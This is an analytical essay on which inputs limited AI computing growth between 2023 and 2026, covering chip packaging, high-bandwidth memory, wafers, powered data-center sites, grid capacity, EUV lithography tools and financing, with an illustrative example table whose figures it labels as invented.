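In 2026 the main limit was chips for the industry as a whole and sites for some companies. In July Hood pointed to prices in the spot market, where customers rent or buy without a long contract, as further evidence of the shortage. The main limit is less clear for the last months of the year than for the first half, because of the late neocloud sites and Amazon's reported stockpile.

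Chip suppliers rationed supply and companies competed for powered buildings in all three years, so neither is a good sign of when the bottleneck changed.

Counts of idle chips and empty halls would be much better evidence, but companies have little reason to publish them. Microsoft reports how much faster it installs GPUs, but not how many days installation takes. CBRE's vacancy rate covers only space without a tenant, so it would miss a leased hall that has power but no servers. Quarterly figures for accelerators delivered but not running, and for megawatts of powered space still without accelerators, would settle much of the argument.

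## What makes the bottleneck move?

A full count of idle chips and empty data halls would show which input was scarce in a given quarter, but not why the shortage moved. Explaining that requires comparing how fast the supply of each input grew. The example below uses invented figures for how many gigawatts of AI computing each input could support in a year. They were chosen so that the shortages occur in roughly the same order as in reality.

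| Year | Packaging | Powered sites | Wafers and memory | New computing | Limit | Gap to next limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | Packaging | 3 |
| 2024 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 6 | Packaging | 2 |
| 2025 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 11 | Powered sites | 1 |
| 2026 | 20 | 22 | 16 | 16 | Wafers and memory | 4 |

Every stage grows every year. Sites become the limit in 2025, even though builders open more of them than ever, because packaging has doubled while sites have grown by only 37.5%.

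If builders respond to the 2025 shortage by adding 3 gigawatts of sites, for a total of 14, new computing rises only from 11 to 12 gigawatts because there is only enough packaging for 12. The other 2 gigawatts of sites stand empty. In 2023, however, adding 3 gigawatts of packaging would have increased new computing by the full 3 gigawatts. The last column gives the maximum gain from expanding the limiting stage alone.

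Like the smallest-stage rule, the example ignores stockpiles, such as the gigawatt of packaged chips left waiting for a site in 2025.

### Relief at one stage exposes the next

When packaging doubles in 2025, new computing grows by 5 gigawatts instead of 6 because the supply of sites limits it. TSMC's expansion had a similar effect, since each extra wafer of packaged chips needed about 41 kilowatts of data-center capacity.

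A second shortage then emerged inside the chip supply chain, in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, published in May 2026, compares the big chip designers' use of each component with its estimated world supply. It finds that packaging was the major bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that HBM then held back chip production through the rest of 2025. That year, the bottleneck looked like memory to people watching chip factories and like powered sites to people watching data centers. Epoch AI's data begin in 2024, so they don't show when the packaging shortage started, but TSMC was already describing it in mid-2023.

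Easing one bottleneck exposes another only while customers still want more computing power than the supply chain can deliver. That was still true in May 2026, when Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to process them. If demand slowed enough, a new packaging plant would just add to spare capacity.

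### Stages expand at different speeds

In the example, packaging capacity grows almost sevenfold between 2023 and 2026, site capacity almost fourfold, and wafer and memory capacity less than twofold. Wafers and memory therefore end up as the limit, even though they start with three times the capacity of packaging.

The supply of advanced processor wafers left even more room for AI growth at first. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. AI companies could hardly take more packaging or HBM from other industries, so growth had to come from new capacity. They could still take wafers from phones and PCs, which delayed the wafer shortage without TSMC having to add capacity.

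That room can disappear quickly. Epoch AI finds that spending on AI chip components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Processor dies stayed at 13 to 14 percent of the total, so spending on them rose about 2.4-fold. If AI's wafer use kept growing at that rate and total supply stayed the same, AI's share of wafers would rise from 12 percent to 28 percent after one year and 67 percent after two. Spending is only a rough guide to wafer use, and TSMC does add capacity. Even so, a supplier that sees AI using an eighth of its wafers may have only about two years' warning of a shortage, and a fab takes two to three years to build. The warning was shorter for N3 because most of the new accelerators moved to that process at once.

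### A shortage attracts money and extra orders

Once people agree on what is scarce, investors pay to produce more of it. In *The AI Bullwhip* (2026), venture investor Tomasz Tunguz counts more than $2 billion of American transformer factory expansions due in 2027 and 2028, along with new turbine production lines. Such investment helps end a shortage, but often years after the shortage makes headlines.

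One bottleneck can also help cause the next. Tunguz argues that the rush for GPUs in 2023 took money from ordinary servers, whose shipments fell by 22 percent. Memory makers lost sales as a result, during a glut that was already costing the industry more than $20 billion, and some cut production by up to 40 percent. The glut dated from the end of the pandemic boom, but the GPU rush probably made the losses worse, and those losses discouraged memory makers from building the fabs they needed in 2026.

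Buyers also order more than they need. Each developer gains by filing speculative requests for power, but together these requests slow the queue for everyone. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) puts AI companies' requests for American grid connections at roughly 1,000 gigawatts. It is a machine-written summary of a SemiAnalysis interview, so the figure is useful only as a rough estimate. SemiAnalysis data from 2025 showed just over 80 gigawatts of American data centers that could open by 2030, which would mean about 12 gigawatts requested for each gigawatt likely to be built. AEP's queue had a similar imbalance.

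Turbines attracted speculators too. Patel says people who foresaw the power shortage bought production slots from GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi between 2023 and 2025 and could later charge a premium for the machines. A manufacturer can't easily tell a speculator's order from one for a power plant that somebody is about to build.

### Suppliers build less than their customers want

Companies that make long-lasting equipment have good reason to distrust a boom. Suppose a chipmaker owns 100 machines and replaces 10 of them each year. If demand for its chips rises by 10 percent, it needs 110 machines, so it orders 20 that year and the machine maker's sales double. If demand then stays level, the chipmaker orders only 11 replacements the next year, and the machine maker's sales fall by almost half. This is one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in what customers buy become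 large swings in orders for suppliers further up the supply chain.

Barry Powell of Siemens, whom Tunguz quotes, described the choice of how much to build as "damned if you do, damned if you don't." A company that builds too little loses customers to competitors, and one that builds too much pays for idle factories.

Patel thinks this caution accumulates along the supply chain. If OpenAI and Anthropic need a certain amount of computing, Nvidia plans for a little less, its suppliers for less still, and some for only half the original amount. TSMC's cuts to capital spending in 2023 and 2024 fit this pattern. Patel says memory makers resumed building fabs only three to six months after prices rose, so the new fabs won't add much supply until late 2027 or 2028.

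TSMC's caution also affected who got its wafers. Patel says TSMC preferred to supply Amazon's ordinary processors over its AI chips because it expected the ordinary processors to grow more steadily. When Google asked for many more TPUs in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. Nvidia had secured its larger share by committing earlier to orders it could not cancel. Such orders move part of the risk from the supplier to the customer, so a supplier's caution depends partly on how much its customers will guarantee.

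It is too early to call the caution a mistake. MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, accepts that data centers are scarce now but expects a glut and then a crash, as happened with railroads and internet networks. McKinsey, in *Powering AI*, considers an oversupply unlikely and tells power companies that building too little may be the greater near-term risk.

The supply of credit could determine which view is right. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's building program and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026) reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals vary widely, so the drop may be temporary. However, Google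 and Broadcom had guaranteed much of the debt for Anthropic's program, and few smaller borrowers could arrange such guarantees. If lenders keep pulling back, money could become the limit for some builders even when chips and sites are available.

### From packaging to lithography machines

Patel has the most developed theory of where the bottleneck goes next. He argues that packaging, power and data centers were in short supply because each needed a new supply chain, but that all of them are fairly simple to expand. Once AI companies had used up the chipmaking capacity that could be shifted from phones and PCs, the limit returned to chips. He expects the limit to be cleanroom space in 2026 and 2027, and the chipmaking machines that go inside the cleanrooms by 2028 or 2029.

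The critical machine is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool, which prints the finest patterns on a wafer with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes it. Patel estimates how many tools it takes to make a gigawatt of Rubin accelerators each year:

1. The 55,000 N3 wafers each go through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures.
2. The memory and 5-nanometer wafers bring the total to about 2 million, or roughly five exposures for each of those 176,000 wafers.
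3. One tool exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time: 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 591,000 exposures a year.
4. 2 million ÷ 591,000 = 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

Those tools cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay far more for EUV tools, but Patel doubts that this would produce more of them, at least quickly. ASML makes about 70 a year and expects to make 80 in 2027, and he thinks it can reach only a little over 100 a year by 2030. Each tool contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, mainly from the German company Zeiss, where perhaps fewer than a thousand specialists do this work. Neither ASML nor Zeiss has tried to expand on the scale that AI companies want.

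Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools in early 2026, and Patel expects about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, 700 could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants 52 gigawatts a year by then, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each want about the same. Elon Musk hopes to put another 100 gigawatts a year in space, which would bring the total to 256 gigawatts a year. These are ambitions, and nobody has placed orders on that scale.

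The date when tools would become the limit is less certain than the arithmetic. On Patel's figures, about 510 tools would exist at the end of 2028, enough for 146 gigawatts a year. If phones, PCs and ordinary servers still needed half of them, the rest could support 73 gigawatts of AI data centers a year. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026 and puts its share of AI data centers at over 70 percent, so the world would add about 28. Demand would then have to grow by about 60 percent a year to reach 73 gigawatts in 2028. That is possible, but if growth paused for a year or two, there would be enough tools.

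Patel's estimate also assumes that the tools run at a constant speed, which he acknowledges is a simplification. At 100 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only 2.5 tools. The number of exposures also varies. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's N3E process uses far fewer EUV layers than the first version of N3.

Older factories offer another way around the limit, since 7-nanometer chips can be made without EUV. Patel is skeptical because large models run across many chips, and moving data between chips is slow. He points out that Blackwell can run some models about 20 times faster than the H100's generation, a much larger gap than their raw arithmetic speeds would suggest. But he also says both generations use the same class of manufacturing process, so better design must account for most of that gain. Some of those design improvements would work on older processes, and Patel agrees that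 chipmakers may turn to those processes if demand becomes extreme enough.

### The case that the grid is slower

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the best argument against Patel. It calls electricity the most severe limit on American computing and chips a secondary concern, because hyperscalers couldn't power the chips they already had. Developers cared most about "speed-to-power," the time it takes a site to get electricity. In Northern Virginia the wait had reached seven years, more than twice as long as it takes to build a fab.

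CSIS explains the shortage by distinguishing a power plant's rated capacity from what it can dependably supply at peak demand. PJM, the grid operator, counts 84 percent of a coal plant's capacity as dependable, but only 13 percent of a solar farm's. A region that closes 10 gigawatts of coal and opens 20 gigawatts of solar therefore gains 10 gigawatts of rated capacity but loses almost 6 gigawatts of dependable capacity. American rated capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, while dependable capacity has stagnated or fallen. CSIS concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, and that each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable capacity in the same region.

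Several other sources support this case:

- Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and warned that the country's energy system was not equipped for such growth.
- The Information reported that Oracle saw room for as many as 20 buildings in Abilene, but that the Texas grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready, which would take several years.
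- NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and blames power hardware. It adds that AEP Ohio had paused all new data-center connections.

Patel and CSIS disagree most directly about spare grid capacity, but both can be right. CSIS finds none because it counts peak hours, which Patel's estimate of 200 gigawatts of idle capacity excludes. How much of that capacity data centers can use depends largely on whether utilities and regulators will accept them if they supply their own power during peaks.

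The two sides also use different measures of speed. The seven-year wait is for one kind of connection in the most crowded market. A developer can avoid it by moving to another state or generating power on site, and CSIS describes companies doing both. By its count, 29 states were on course to more than double their data-center capacity. Utilities can also keep old coal plants open, which leaves more of the new supply for data centers. A company that can't get N3 wafers has far fewer alternatives, and nearly all of them require a different chip.

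The United States has expanded its power supply quickly before, adding more than 220 gigawatts of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, about 44 a year, according to CSIS. Today's turbine backlog makes that pace hard to repeat before 2030 with large turbines alone, so Patel's case depends on the smaller, less efficient machines. His argument is stronger for the industry as a whole than for a particular site. For a gigawatt campus in Virginia, or the remaining buildings in Abilene, getting power from the grid may well take longer than building a fab.

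### A 2024 forecast that put power first

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest single training run, measured in arithmetic operations, that each input would allow by the end of the decade. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Input | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
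| Power across many American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably be the first limit and chip production the second, but its ranges for the two overlap so much that the order was never certain. The forecast was also about one company's largest training run, so it doesn't directly predict which input would limit the whole industry in a given year.

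Its power estimate was based on the cautious assumption that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected. That left about 30 gigawatts for all American AI data centers in 2030, up from 3 at the end of 2023. But by the end of 2025, the world's AI chips already needed about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If 64 percent of that was in the United States, as in BloombergNEF's scenario, American chips already needed about 19 gigawatts. Some of those chips may not yet have had a data center to run in, but the 2030 estimate was clearly too low.

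In December 2025, Epoch AI changed its emphasis and argued in a newsletter that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. It has also found that AI's power use is split about equally among training, experiments and running finished models. Companies can run finished models across many smaller sites, which makes a shortage of gigawatt connections easier to work around.

Epoch AI's forecast also underestimated the pressure on wafer supply. Epoch AI assumed that data-center GPUs would take about 20 percent of leading-edge wafers and did not expect wafer production to be the main limit. It thought Nvidia could plausibly outbid phone makers for most of TSMC's best capacity, but left this out of its main forecast. Two years later, Chiam and colleagues put AI's share of N3 at just under 60 percent.

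### One moving bottleneck or several close together?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that processor wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023. The bottleneck may therefore have hardly moved, while news coverage shifted among several inputs with similar limits.

The two possibilities differ in what happens when one input grows. If there is a single clear bottleneck, other stages have unused capacity, so expanding the scarce input increases the computing that comes online almost in proportion. If several limits are close together, expanding only one adds little computing, as with sites in the 2025 example, while expanding all of them adds a lot. A late turbine or a faulty batch of chips can then change which input is scarcest without much changing how much computing comes online.

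Spending alone doesn't show whether a component is in short supply or chips are just using more of it. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent. Newer accelerators contain more memory, so its share would have risen even without a shortage, and the change doesn't establish that the limit moved from packaging to memory. Separate figures for price and quantity would help, because a sharp rise in price while output barely grows is a better sign of a limit than higher spending.

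The capacity limits of different stages should often end up close together, because suppliers don't want to pay for capacity that other stages can't use. TSMC planned its CoWoS packaging around its N3 wafer supply and sent teams to check on data centers. Such planning works less well when stages have very different lead times. A supplier can adjust a packaging line to a change in wafer supply within months, but a chipmaker planning a fab has to guess how many data-center sites will be ready three years later.

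By this test, 2023 had one clear bottleneck, packaging, since wafers were plentiful. The limits were probably much closer together in 2025, when HBM, packaging and powered sites were all short. The same was probably true in 2026, when the memory shortage might soon have limited the gains from adding N3 wafers alone.

TSMC's new N3 fabs will provide a useful test once their first chips reach data centers, probably in 2028. If the number of working accelerators then rises about as fast as the wafer supply, N3 was a much tighter limit than HBM or power. If the extra processors have to wait for HBM or for powered sites, those limits were nearly as tight as N3.
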